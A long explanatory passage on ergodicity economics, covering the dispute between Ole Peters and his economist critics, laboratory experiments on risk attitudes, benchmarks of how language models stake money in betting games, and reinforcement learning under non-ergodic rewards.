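The second condition is that no single bet can take all of the bettor's wealth. In the coin game a loss can't exceed the stake, and the combined stake never reaches 100 percent. Even after 98 heads in a row the stake is 98 percent, so a tail leaves the bettor with 2 percent of their wealth. The guarantee fails if losses have no limit. *Eventually LIL Regret* (2025) shows that, with unbounded data, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds in the worst case. Regret stays small on almost every path if the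 data follow suitable probability laws, but the bettor must then rely on an assumption about extreme results that Cover's method did not need.

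## Time averages, ensemble averages and the dispute over ergodicity economics

Kelly's rule and Cover's method both aim to make the logarithm of wealth grow as fast as possible. Samuelson regarded this goal as reflecting only one taste for risk among many. The physicist Ole Peters argues that the right function of wealth to maximize depends little on taste, because it follows from how a person's wealth changes over time. He began working on the idea around 2006, and he and his colleagues call it ergodicity economics. Several economists consider it mistaken, and one has called it pseudoscience.

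### When a quantity is ergodic

In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), Peters starts from a standard equation. Let $X(t)$ be a random process and $f$ some quantity that depends on its state. The quantity is ergodic if, with probability 1,

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T f(X(t))\,dt = \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

The left side is the time average along one history, and the right side is the ensemble average. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, add that the ensemble average must stay constant over time, because otherwise the time average would have no single value to equal.

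According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the time average can fail to equal the expected value either because it never settles down or because it settles at a different value. The "Heaven or Hell" problem is an example of the second case, since the expected reward is 1/2 per round but any single agent receives either 0 or 1 forever.

A game can contain both ergodic and non-ergodic quantities. In the game where a player wins 50 dollars or loses 40, the player's money is not ergodic, because its expected value rises by 5 dollars a round. The change per round is ergodic, because its average along any one history approaches 5 dollars.

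In the percentage game, where heads adds 50 percent and tails takes away 40, even the change in dollars is not ergodic, because it depends on how much the player holds. The change in the logarithm does not depend on that. It is either $\ln 1.5$ or $\ln 0.6$, and its average is

$$\tfrac12\ln 1.5 + \tfrac12\ln 0.6 = -0.0527.$$

In the long run, one player's wealth therefore shrinks by about 5.1 percent a round, while the expected value grows by 5 percent. A player who stakes the Kelly fraction, one quarter of current wealth, has an average log change of 0.0062, or growth of about 0.6 percent a round. At a stake of one half, a head and a tail cancel, so the growth rate is zero.

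### Where the expected value goes

A head leaves the player with 2.5 times as much as a tail would. A sequence with many heads therefore adds much more to the expected value than one with few, and most of the expected value comes from sequences in which about five in seven tosses are heads. The probability that a fair coin produces such a sequence falls by about 9 percent with each additional round.

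| Rounds | Expected holding | Median holding | Luckiest histories that make up half the expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 163 dollars | 59 dollars | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | about 13,150 dollars | 52 cents | 1 in 160,000 |
| 1,000 | about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ dollars | practically zero | fewer than 1 in $10^{42}$ |

Among a million players, about six would have such a history after 100 rounds. After 150 rounds, probably none would, and the group's average would usually fall far short of the expected value. Peters and Gell-Mann note that the number of players needed for the average to match the expected value grows exponentially with time.

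Investments show the same gap between average and typical growth. *Wealth Taxation as a Drift Modification* (2026) finds that a proportional wealth tax lowers both by the same amount, so mean wealth can keep rising while the typical investor gets poorer.

Sharing can bring players' long-run growth closer to the expected value. Two players who each toss their own coin and split their combined money evenly after every round lose only 0.2 percent a round in the long run, and three players who do this gain 1.6 percent. Peters accepts the expected value as a guide for a large group that pools its money, but not for one person.

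### Growth in place of utility

Peters and Gell-Mann begin by asking how a gamble would repeat. They then look for an ergodicity transformation, a function $v$ of wealth $x$ whose changes have equal time and ensemble averages. The person should choose the gamble with the highest average value of

$$g = \frac{\Delta v(x)}{\Delta t},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time the gamble takes. If wealth changes by fixed amounts, $v$ is simply $x$, and if it changes by percentages, $v$ is $\ln x$. For other cases, Peters takes the growth process without its randomness and uses the inverse function. If a fortune grows like the square of time, to 1, 4, 9 and then 16 dollars, its square root rises by 1 each time, so $v$ is $\sqrt{x}$. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer had proposed the same function in the 18th century as a measure of how useful money is.

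Dividing by time matters when gambles take different amounts of time or payments come at different intervals. Peters compares a job that pays 12,000 dollars a year with one that pays 2,000 dollars a month. He would take the second, although each payment is smaller, because his wealth would grow faster.

On this account, caution need not be part of anyone's personality. Someone who maximizes growth accepts the fixed-amount game but refuses to stake everything in the percentage game, so they appear more cautious in the second. How cautious they appear also depends on their wealth. Under the logarithmic rule, a person offered a single toss to win 50 dollars or lose 40 should accept only if they have more than 200 dollars.

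The logarithm makes total loss infinitely bad. Peters and Gell-Mann consider this realistic, because nobody whose wealth changes by percentages can recover from zero. They use the point against Karl Menger, who argued in 1934 that utility must have an upper limit. Menger's argument builds on the St. Petersburg lottery, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize starts at 1 dollar and doubles with every tail. The expected prize is infinite, but by the logarithmic rule someone with 1,000 dollars should pay only about 6 dollars to play.

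Menger pointed out that if the prizes grow fast enough, the expected logarithm is infinite too, so the player should apparently pay any price. Peters and Gell-Mann answer that the player would never pay as much as their whole wealth plus the smallest prize, because that could bankrupt them. This limits the price, but under the rule the player should still pay any amount below the limit, which almost nobody would do.

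Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, present growth maximization as a postulate about how people behave. Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, works out which conditions a person's preferences must satisfy for the postulate to describe them, and *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) applies the approach to games between several players. In June 2025 Peters and Adamou published what the Santa Fe Institute calls the first textbook on ergodicity economics. It opens with the percentage coin game.

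### Does expected utility theory assume ergodicity?

The critics dispute what Peters concludes about economics and about how people should choose, not the mathematics itself, much of which is older than the programme. Peters credits Kelly for the betting rule and traces the underlying inequality between the two kinds of mean to Euclid.

Peters writes that expected utility theory makes "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". In his view, the theory averages over copies of a person in parallel universes, whereas a real person lives through only one history. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that the theory needs no assumption about time. It ranks probability distributions by their expected utility, and one person can use it for a single decision even if they never receive the average.

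Doctor and colleagues are right that expected utility does not require an average over time or over many copies of a situation. Someone who insures a house against fire for one year is weighing an outcome that will probably never happen, and can do so without averaging over many years or many houses. The best-known justifications of expected utility rest on conditions for consistent preferences.

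The coin game does not show an error in economics either. Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, points out that a person with logarithmic utility would also refuse Peters's sequence of bets. Even Samuelson's bold investor Tom, whose utility is the square root of wealth, would refuse to stake everything, because each round would lower his expected utility by 0.03 percent. *Meetup notes Ole Peters on ergodicity*, a LessWrong post, also objects that utility theory always allowed people to take a logarithm before averaging. A statistics blog post, *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020), argues more simply that people turn down the coin because they don't like uncertainty.

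Peters and Gell-Mann think the idea of a one-off gamble is a mistake, because every bet affects what a person can do afterwards. Someone who loses their house, for example, cannot bet it again. They admit that their methods were not developed for a bet with nothing after it, such as one where the player dies right after the toss.

The economist Matthew Ford replies in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that utility theory can still evaluate a repeated gamble. Ford explains that two rounds of the coin game are equivalent to one bet with a 25 percent chance of losing 64 percent, a 50 percent chance of losing 10 percent and a 25 percent chance of gaining 125 percent. A person who cares only about the final amount can evaluate that bet like any other.

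Another economist, Rao, in *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, asks how anyone could use the growth criterion to distinguish one toss from a package of two, since an endless series of either looks the same. The difference can matter to a debtor who has 100 dollars and must repay 140 tomorrow. A single toss saves them half the time and a commitment to two tosses only a quarter of the time, but both fail the growth criterion.

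### A certain loss or a near-certain fortune

Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which wealth changes multiplicatively, but under the growth criterion the better choice is one that hardly anyone would make. A person starts with $10,000 and chooses between two processes, each lasting three rounds.

Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, so after three rounds the person always has a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 and by $10^{-200{,}000}$ otherwise. The person has a $0.9999^3$, or 99.97 percent, chance of three good rounds, which would leave them with 10 million dollars.

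In logarithms to base 10, the growth rates per round are

$$g_A = -3, \qquad g_B = 0.9999 \times 1 - 0.0001 \times 200{,}000 \approx -19.$$

The growth criterion therefore ranks A above B.

A defender could answer that growth rates describe the long run and that three rounds are too few. The chance that Process B has met with disaster reaches one half only after about 6,900 rounds. But Doctor and colleagues note that a similar example can be built for any finite number of rounds by making the disaster rare enough and bad enough.

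The strange ranking comes from the logarithm, which is vastly higher for a thousandth of a cent than for $10^{-199{,}996}$ dollars, although neither amount buys anything. If every amount below one cent counted as one cent, B would rank far higher. Someone with logarithmic utility would make the same odd choice, so the example is not a problem for Peters alone. But an economist can choose another utility function, while Peters's rule prescribes the logarithm whenever wealth changes by percentages.

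### Spending along the way

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories on a standard problem. An investor divides money between a safe asset with return $r$ and a risky one with mean return $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$. If the risky share is $\theta$, the growth rate is

$$g(\theta) = r + (\mu-r)\theta - \tfrac12\sigma^2\theta^2,$$

which is highest at $\theta = (\mu-r)/\sigma^2$. Expected utility with the usual power functions gives

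$$\theta = \frac{\mu-r}{\gamma\sigma^2},$$

where $\gamma$ measures the investor's aversion to risk. Logarithmic utility is the case $\gamma = 1$, and there the two answers are the same.

Toda then has the investor live through youth, middle age and retirement, earning an income in each stage and deciding how much to spend and how to invest the rest. Economists can solve this problem once they specify the investor's preferences and income, but Toda finds nothing in ergodicity economics that determines how much to spend. Taken literally, maximizing wealth growth would mean spending nothing, because spent money stops growing, and an insurer following the same rule would never pay a dividend.

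Doctor and colleagues similarly object that a growth rate does not capture people's desire to avoid large temporary drops in income or to have more to spend while they are raising children. The economist John Kay, Ford's coauthor, adds in his essay *Ergodicity* (2022) that people are unlikely to be indifferent to the states they pass through on the way.

Peters's general answer is that growth maximization is a null model, a deliberately simple first description with the usual shortcomings of such models. Peters and Gell-Mann also promised to extend the method beyond fixed amounts and percentages. Researchers have since extended it to other kinds of change, and Baumann and colleagues describe learning agents that estimate the transformation from data, but this work still does not determine how much to spend.

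Toda calls the programme "pseudoscience" because, he claims, it makes few testable predictions. This is too harsh, since his own portfolio problem supplies one, and Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues have since tested people under different wealth dynamics in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*. Peters's side makes nearly the same accusation against expected utility theory, saying that it can fit almost any behavior because nothing in it determines the utility function.

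### The exchange in *Econ Journal Watch*

In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as the old idea of growth maximization with "a new metaphysical justification". They argue that any general theory of choice under uncertainty must include psychology, and that Peters and his colleagues misunderstand how utility theories work.

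Eleven authors, including Peters, responded in the same issue with *Reply* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen et al., 2023). They read Ford and Kay as claiming that the theory works only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They call this a misunderstanding and say that uncertainty is large where their model operates. They also cite laboratory experiments in which the two theories make different predictions.

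The percentage coin shows why the two sides could disagree about this. In the long run, someone who cares about the growth rate faces almost no uncertainty, while someone who cares about the money faces more and more. After $n$ rounds, the growth rate (the average log change per round) typically differs from −0.053 by about $0.46/\sqrt{n}$, but the logarithm of wealth typically differs from its mean by about $0.46\sqrt{n}$. A typical deviation therefore multiplies or divides the player's money by about 100 after 100 rounds, and by nearly $10^{20}$ after 10,000 rounds.

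In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay (2024) say that the eleven authors misread their paper and that its criticism remains unanswered. The numerical point about uncertainty can be settled, but it gives no one a reason to care about the growth rate rather than the money.

### Is growth the right goal?

In May 2025 Peters and the neuroscientist Oliver Hulme tried to supply such a reason in *Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility*. More wealth always means more utility, whatever the utility function, so they conclude that people who maximize growth will, in the long run, end up with more actual utility than people who maximize expected utility.

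In their example, an investor can borrow without interest to buy an asset with a mean return of 5 percent a year and a volatility of 20 percent. Growth is highest when the investor holds 1.25 times their wealth in the asset. An investor with $\gamma = 0.25$ would hold five times their wealth in it. This investor's expected wealth rises quickly, but their typical wealth falls by about 22 percent a year. Peters and Hulme call this result embarrassing for expected utility theory.

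This is a good argument against anyone who borrows that heavily, but it is much weaker against cautious investors such as Samuelson's Harriet, who has a $\gamma$ of 2 and would put 62.5 percent of her wealth in the asset. The growth maximizer will almost certainly overtake her eventually, but has only about a 65 percent chance of being ahead after 40 years and needs nearly 700 years for a 95 percent chance. By Samuelson's earlier argument, her own, safer share also gives her higher expected utility than the growth maximizer's share over any period.

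Rao questions the assumption that people maximize growth. A professional gambler may do so, but someone playing a friendly game of poker may not. He thinks Peters can say what follows if a person wants the highest growth rate, but not that everyone wants it. He also doubts that the theory avoids psychology, because it assumes that people know the odds and care about growth. The economists have the better case here, because the mathematics identifies the strategy with the fastest growth, but a person still needs some reason to want it.

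The person also needs to know how the gamble repeats. Peters and Gell-Mann say the problem is underspecified without it. Kay doubts that people have this information for most decisions in business and finance, where they can't list all the outcomes and the odds may change. He thinks neither utility theory nor a rival set of axioms helps much there. *Why machines will still not rule the world* similarly says that an example as simple as the coin does not generalize to real complex systems.

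Ford raises a further difficulty about ruin with the example of a gambler who has an edge at a casino and plans to give the winnings to charity, but has limited cash. If the cash runs out early, the gambler can't play again that night, so zero is an absorbing barrier for that night. Ford sees no reason why this gambler should need a different theory of choice from someone who can buy chips with a credit card.

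Treating ruin as a wholly special case could also demand too much. In Ford's example, the possibility of an asteroid strike might seem to require people to drop everything else and work on preventing it. The logarithm raises a related problem, because any option that could reduce wealth to zero has an expected growth rate of minus infinity, whether the chance is one in ten or one in a billion. When every option carries some such risk, the growth criterion cannot rank them, even if one is far safer than the others.

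## Experiments on how people and AI models bet

Peters's theory predicts that people will become more cautious when they move from a game with fixed gains and losses to one where their wealth changes by percentages. The simplest version of utility theory, in which each person has one fixed attitude to risk, predicts no change. Two experiments in Copenhagen tested these predictions. In other experiments, people or AI models chose their own stakes, and many bet far too much.

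### The Copenhagen experiment

In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), Meder, Rabe and colleagues had 18 people gamble inside a brain scanner on two separate days. Everyone started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about 155 dollars. They first watched a long series of abstract images, nine different ones a day, and learned how each changed their money. On one day the images added or removed up to 428 kroner, and on the other they multiplied the person's money by a factor between roughly one half and two.

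The participants then made 312 choices a day, each between two pairs of images. A pair stood for a coin toss between its two images. Nobody saw the results of the tosses. At the end of the day, a computer picked ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied them to the participant's money to determine the payout, which could not exceed 2,000 kroner.

Meder and colleagues used these choices to estimate each person's risk aversion $\gamma$, which is 0 for someone who maximizes expected money and 1 for someone with logarithmic utility. A growth maximizer would have a $\gamma$ of 0 on the day with fixed amounts and 1 on the day with percentages. The average $\gamma$ was 1.001 higher on the day with percentages, with a 95 percent interval from 0.83 to 1.17, and all 18 people had a higher $\gamma$ that day. The most likely values were 0.15 for fixed amounts and 1.15 for percentages.

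The raw choices show a less clear pattern than the fitted scores. The two rules disagreed on only 25 of the 312 choices each day. On the percentage day, participants followed the logarithmic rule in 72 percent of these. On the fixed-amount day they followed it in 49 percent, although someone who consistently maximized expected money would never have done so. Participants were clearly less cautious on the fixed-amount day, but these choices show no preference for maximizing expected money.

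Doctor and colleagues objected that the analysis in an early version of the study treated each choice as if it were the only one and its result were paid out directly. Participants received only the final payout, which depended on all their choices together, so utility theory should be applied to that payout. Participants could not have worked out the odds of each final payout, and Doctor and colleagues suggested that this uncertainty was greater on the percentage day because people find compound growth hard to judge. Many people dislike unknown odds, so participants might have played more safely that day even if their utility function had not changed.

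### The follow-up

Skjold and colleagues, whose team includes Peters and Hulme, published a larger version of the experiment in July 2026. They fixed their main analysis in advance and used data from 58 people, none with training in finance or mathematics. Participants again learned the effects of nine images and then made 160 choices in each of two sessions. This time they saw their wealth on the screen, and it changed after every choice. The payout was proportional to their final wealth and averaged about 75 dollars.

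The estimated risk aversion for the group was 0.10 with fixed amounts and 1.06 with percentages, close to the predicted 0 and 1. Every participant's estimate was higher with percentages. People who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be so in the other. Skjold and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2021 data and found a similar increase.

The new design addresses the complaint that outcomes were hidden, and it makes each gamble build on the last. It only partly addresses the main objection, because participants still received nothing until the end and each choice was still judged in the analysis by its effect on current wealth.

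This can make a person's tastes appear to change between sessions when they haven't. Suppose a player always has logarithmic utility for the final payout, holds 1,000 points and expects to finish the fixed-amount session with about 5,000. Winning or losing 300 points now changes the expected final amount by only 6 percent, and the logarithm is almost a straight line over so small a range. The player would therefore choose almost as if maximizing expected points, and an analysis based on the current 1,000 points would give a risk aversion of about 0.2. In the percentage session, each gamble multiplies the current and final amounts by the same factor, so the same analysis would give a risk aversion of 1.

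Such a player's score in the fixed-amount session should rise toward 1 near the end, when there is little left to win. Skjold and colleagues found the same difference between sessions in the first half of the choices as in the second, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Looking at only the last few choices would be a better test. Paying people after each round, and letting them spend the money, would address the objection more directly.

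In a Brussels experiment with simpler gambles, reported in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) gave 81 people 80 choices, mostly between a safer and a riskier gamble with the same expected value. When gains and losses were percentages of a player's wealth, the safer gamble always had the higher growth rate, while with fixed amounts the growth rates were equal. Participants who saw a clock counting up as they chose picked the safer gamble more often than the others in the percentage game, but not in the fixed-amount game.

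The participants were economics students. Vanhoyweghen suggests that those without a clock had time to calculate expected values, as their courses had taught them, while the others relied on intuition. The prizes complicate this explanation because only the six people with the highest final capital won money, which gave students who thought it through a reason to prefer risky gambles.

### A coin that favors the player

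None of these participants could decide how much to stake. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, let people choose their stakes in the 60 percent coin game. They gave 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, 25 dollars each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. The players knew that the coin landed heads 60 percent of the time and could bet any part of their money on either side. They could keep their winnings up to a limit of 250 dollars, but they learned about the limit only when a bet could bring them to it.

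According to Haghani and Dewey's simulations, a player who always staked between 10 and 20 percent of their money on heads had a 95 percent chance of reaching the limit. In the actual experiment, only 21 percent of the players reached the limit or came close, and 28 percent went bust, finishing with less than 2 dollars. The average payout was 91 dollars.

The average stake was 15 percent, a little below the Kelly fraction of 20 percent, but people varied their stakes erratically, and 18 of them bet everything on a single toss. Some thought they should double their bets after losses. Two thirds bet on tails at least once, and people who often bet on tails were more likely to do so after a run of heads, as if tails were due. Only five had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of them still did poorly.

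Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, defends some of the large bets. For someone with savings elsewhere, 25 dollars is a tiny part of total wealth, so even a person with logarithmic utility might stake the full 25 dollars. But his argument assumes that winnings have no limit. With the limit of 250 dollars, a player who always staked everything, or just enough to reach the limit, would reach it only about 19 percent of the time. Players did not know the limit in advance, which excuses some large early bets, but having savings elsewhere is not a reason to bet on tails.

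### Language models at a slot machine

Researchers have since run betting experiments on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, tested six: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 3.1 8B. These were mostly small models, released in 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

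Each model started with 100 dollars at a simulated slot machine that paid three times the stake with probability 0.3, so the model lost an average of 10 percent of what it bet. It could stop at any time. Each model played 1,600 games with every bet fixed at 10 dollars and 1,600 in which it could choose any stake from 5 to 100 dollars. The games used 32 different sets of instructions.

The models went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1 percent of games with fixed bets, and in 5 to 72 percent of games when they could choose how much to bet. LLaMA had the largest increase, from 0.4 to 72.3 percent.

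Part of this difference could come from the larger bets. A player who stakes 10 dollars at a time needs at least ten losses to go broke, while one who stakes all 100 dollars has a 70 percent chance of going broke in the first round. Lee and colleagues therefore ran another test with three of the models. One group of games fixed the stake at 10, 30, 50 or 70 dollars, and the other let the model bet any amount up to the same limit. The models still went bankrupt more often when they could choose their bets, by 7 to 45 percentage points, even though they could bet less.

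They did so because they kept playing. GPT-4o-mini, for example, made many moderate bets over 17 to 20 rounds when the maximum was 70 dollars. The longer game favored the machine, as in Siegrist's comparison of two gamblers.

A further test on LLaMA changed one rule at a time. The bankruptcy rate was 2 percent when every stake was 70 dollars and 5 percent when the model had to keep the stake it picked at the start. It rose to 85 percent when the model could pick a new stake each round. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase to choices made after a loss, when the models tended to bet a larger share of their remaining money. But in a related comparison of fixed and changeable stakes, LLaMA placed no bet in 44 of 100 fixed-stake games, so some of the gap reflects how often it played.

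In a separate investment game, prompts that told the models to set their own profit goals increased the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 percent, and the models often raised their goals during play. In the slot-machine game, an instruction to maximize expected value reduced the harm from variable betting, as expected, because the best choice in that game is not to play.

### Newer models and the size of their bets

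A slot machine tests whether a model will stop playing a bad game. Grady and colleagues' KellyBench (April 2026) also tests whether it can find good bets and decide how much to stake on them. Five models each bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League football season five times, using past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds. The table scales the starting bankroll to 100,000 pounds.

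| Model | Average final bankroll | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92,063 pounds | +34% | −33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88,771 pounds | +22% | −45% |
| GLM-5 | 48,395 pounds | −14% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34,029 pounds | +34% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10,421 pounds | −78% | −100% |

Six of the 25 runs lost everything and only three made a profit. Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to forecasts that were worse than the bookmakers' odds. Most models had tested their strategies on old data and found profits that did not recur, much as Thorp warned. A bettor who knew that their forecasts were worse than the odds would have staked as little as possible. The rules required at least one bet on each match day but allowed penny stakes. One GPT-5.4 run switched to penny bets after concluding that it had no edge.

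Bad staking made the losses worse. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly criterion, but in seven runs the model wrote code for Kelly stakes and never used it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for betting a quarter of the Kelly stake, then accidentally put 98 percent of its remaining bankroll on a match between Burnley and Luton.

Haghani's firm, Elm Wealth, found a similar gap between knowing the Kelly criterion and using it in AI models' betting. In *Do AIs Make Good Traders?* (2026), Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all gave excellent answers based on Kelly when asked how they would play the 60 percent coin game, but they did not apply the idea when they bet on stocks and bonds. Gemini would have made a small profit if it had cut all its bets by 90 percent.

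Agents built on the same four model families also bet on the 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that Grok's stakes correlated strongly with its confidence (0.85) but weakly with its claimed edge over the market (0.13), which a Kelly bettor would use to set stakes. Gemini staked an average of 84 dollars out of a possible 100, and its bankroll swung the most. Claude staked more when it was less confident, often on bets against the market, and was the only one to lose money overall. Luck may explain much of the difference in profits, because the results come from a single tournament.

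*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models on single gambles. In one test, a model chose between a sure sum and a coin toss that paid either 50% or 150% of a stated average. The table shows how far below that average the sure sum could fall before the model preferred to gamble.

| Model | Average of 10 dollars | Average of 10 million dollars |
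|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

If the gamble were their entire wealth, Samuelson's three investors would accept reductions of about 7 percent (Tom), 13 percent (Dick) and 25 percent (Harriet). At the highest stakes, GPT-5.6 Sol was about as cautious as Tom, and Claude Sonnet 5 was about as cautious as Harriet. At 10 dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol maximized expected value. That is reasonable for one small bet, but a bettor who did the same with a whole bankroll in every round would stake everything on every favorable bet. The test didn't include repeated bets, so it doesn't show whether the model would do that.

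Some scenarios had something like a barrier, where a bad result would trigger a stated consequence such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Some models were cautious in these scenarios and stayed cautious however Mikaelson and colleagues reworded the question. When the bad result was only a lower number, such as less revenue, rewording the question had much more effect on the choices of models that were cautious. The researchers tentatively suggest that a stated threshold gives a model one clear rule, never to cross it, while a lower number leaves the model to decide each time whether to be cautious.

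## Reinforcement learning that optimizes long-run growth

An agent can also learn how much to bet by trial and error, and what it learns depends on which average its training maximizes. Baumann and colleagues trained an agent on the percentage coin game using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps toward actions that earned more than expected. The agent learned a losing strategy.

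The experiment comes from an earlier paper, *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023). The agent starts with 100 dollars and chooses what share of its money to bet in each round. Its reward is the number of dollars it wins or loses. After 100,000 training games, the agent played 100 games of 1,000 rounds each. The researchers then repeated the training with two other rewards.

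| Reward during training | Median holding after 1,000 rounds | Mean of the 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| Change in dollars | 0.00025 dollars | 115 dollars |
| Change in the logarithm of the holding | 5,645 dollars | 15,883 dollars |
| Change in a function learned from data | 17,517 dollars | 956,884 dollars |

The first agent did about as badly as a player who always stakes a little over two thirds of the holding, and the second about as well as one who always stakes 10 percent. Always staking the Kelly fraction, one quarter, would give a median of about 49,800 dollars, so even the better agents fell well short. Some agents trained on the logarithm got stuck at a stake of zero and so lost nothing.

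The first agent also had the lowest mean, although it was trained to maximize it. When the researchers ran its policy a million times instead of 100, the mean rose to about 48,000 dollars because a few games were extremely lucky. This is probably still far below the true expected value. At a constant stake of two thirds, the expected holding after 1,000 rounds is more than $10^{16}$ dollars, and nearly all of that comes from games too rare to appear even in a million runs.

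### When rewards are ergodic

Rewards are ergodic if the expected reward in every round equals the long-run average along a single run. Reinforcement-learning researchers more often apply the word to Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain when the agent follows a fixed policy. The chain is ergodic if it can reach every state from every other and does not move through its states in a fixed cycle.

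Baumann and colleagues prove two results that connect these ideas, for environments with finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the current step. The first is that an ergodic chain gives ergodic rewards if its starting state follows the chain's long-run distribution. Suppose a machine earns 10 points on each day it works and nothing while it is under repair. After a working day it has a 10 percent chance of being under repair the next day, and after a repair day it has a 50 percent chance of working. In the long run it works five days in six and averages 8.33 points a day. If it has a five-in-six chance of working on the first day, its expected reward on every day equals this time average.

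A machine that starts in working order has an expected reward of 10 points on the first day, 9 on the second and 8.6 on the third, gradually approaching 8.33. The paper calls such cases asymptotically ergodic, and its second result covers them. The conditions for this result are weaker, since the chain may leave some states forever as long as it always ends up in the same group of states and does not cycle. The "Heaven or Hell" problem does not meet these conditions because an agent can end up in either of two places.

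Neither result covers the coin game. The reward in dollars depends on the current holding, which depends on all the earlier rewards. Designers can make the holding part of the state, but then the number of states is unlimited and the holding never settles into a stable distribution. Rewards can also be non-ergodic because the environment keeps changing, for instance when several agents learn at once and each has to respond to the others' changing behavior.

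### Why average-reward learning does not help

Average-reward reinforcement learning drops discounting and maximizes the reward per step over an unlimited run. This sounds like the time average, but its objective is

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right],$$

which takes the expected value first. Over 100 rounds of the coin game, a player who stakes everything gains about 130 dollars a round in expectation, compared with about 2.50 dollars for a Kelly bettor. The gap widens as the game gets longer, so the method still favors staking everything.

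Averaging over histories before taking the long-run limit can give a completely different answer from taking the limit first. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a plant population that grows by 30 percent in a good year and shrinks by 25 percent in a bad one, with equal odds. The expected population grows by 2.5 percent a year, so its limit is infinite. But a good year and a bad year together multiply the population by 0.975, so it dies out in almost every history. Taking the limit along each history first and then averaging therefore gives an expected population of zero.

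### The delivery robot is a different case

The delivery robot earns an expected 89 points a trip on the risky direct route and 80 on the safe one. Baumann and colleagues treat this as another example of misleading expected values, but ordinary expected reward also favors the safe route if the designers model destruction as an absorbing state that earns nothing and discount later trips only slightly.

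Let $\beta$ be the discount factor per trip. The two routes are then worth

$$V_{\text{safe}} = \frac{80}{1-\beta}, \qquad V_{\text{direct}} = \frac{89.1}{1-0.99\beta}.$$

The factor 0.99 is the chance that the robot survives to make the next trip. The safe route is worth more whenever $\beta$ exceeds about 0.92.

This calculation discounts both kinds of trip equally, although the safe one takes twice as long. If the designers instead discount each time step, and the robot receives the points for a trip at its end, the threshold is about 0.9992 per step. At 0.999, the direct route is still worth more, with about 4,440 points compared with 3,960 for the safe route. A designer who picks a familiar value such as 0.99 could therefore produce a robot that takes the direct route until someone destroys it.

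Average-reward learning also solves the robot's problem, since the robot earns 80 points a trip forever on the safe route, while its long-run average on the direct route is zero. Baumann and colleagues list absorbing states as one cause of non-ergodicity, which is correct under the strict definition. Under their second result, however, the robot's rewards are asymptotically ergodic, because a robot that always takes the direct route is eventually destroyed in every history, so the average over time and the average across histories both fall to zero.

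The problem in the robot example is therefore a shortsighted objective, which designers can fix by extending its time horizon. A longer horizon does not help in the coin game, where designers have to change the quantity that the agent maximizes. Neither change reveals dangers that the agent has not yet discovered, which is one reason to let agents ask for help.

### Learning the transformation from data

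For the coin, the logarithm is the ergodicity transformation. In an unfamiliar environment, nobody knows the right transformation in advance, so the 2023 paper estimates one from a record of the agent's accumulated reward.

The method first collects a complete run and notes, for each step, the accumulated reward and the square of the next change. It then fits a smooth curve $v(u)$ to show how large the squared change typically is when the accumulated reward is $u$. The transformation is

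$$h(x) = \int^{x} \frac{du}{\sqrt{v(u)}},$$

and the agent trains on the changes in $h$. Where changes tend to be large, $h$ rises slowly, so that a typical change in $h$ is about the same size everywhere.

In the coin game at full stake, a player who holds $u$ dollars wins $0.5u$ or loses $0.4u$. The mean squared change is $0.205u^2$, so the integral is about $2.2\ln x$, a constant multiple of the logarithm. In the game where the amounts won and lost are fixed, the mean squared change does not depend on the holding, so $h$ is a straight line and the agent still maximizes dollars.

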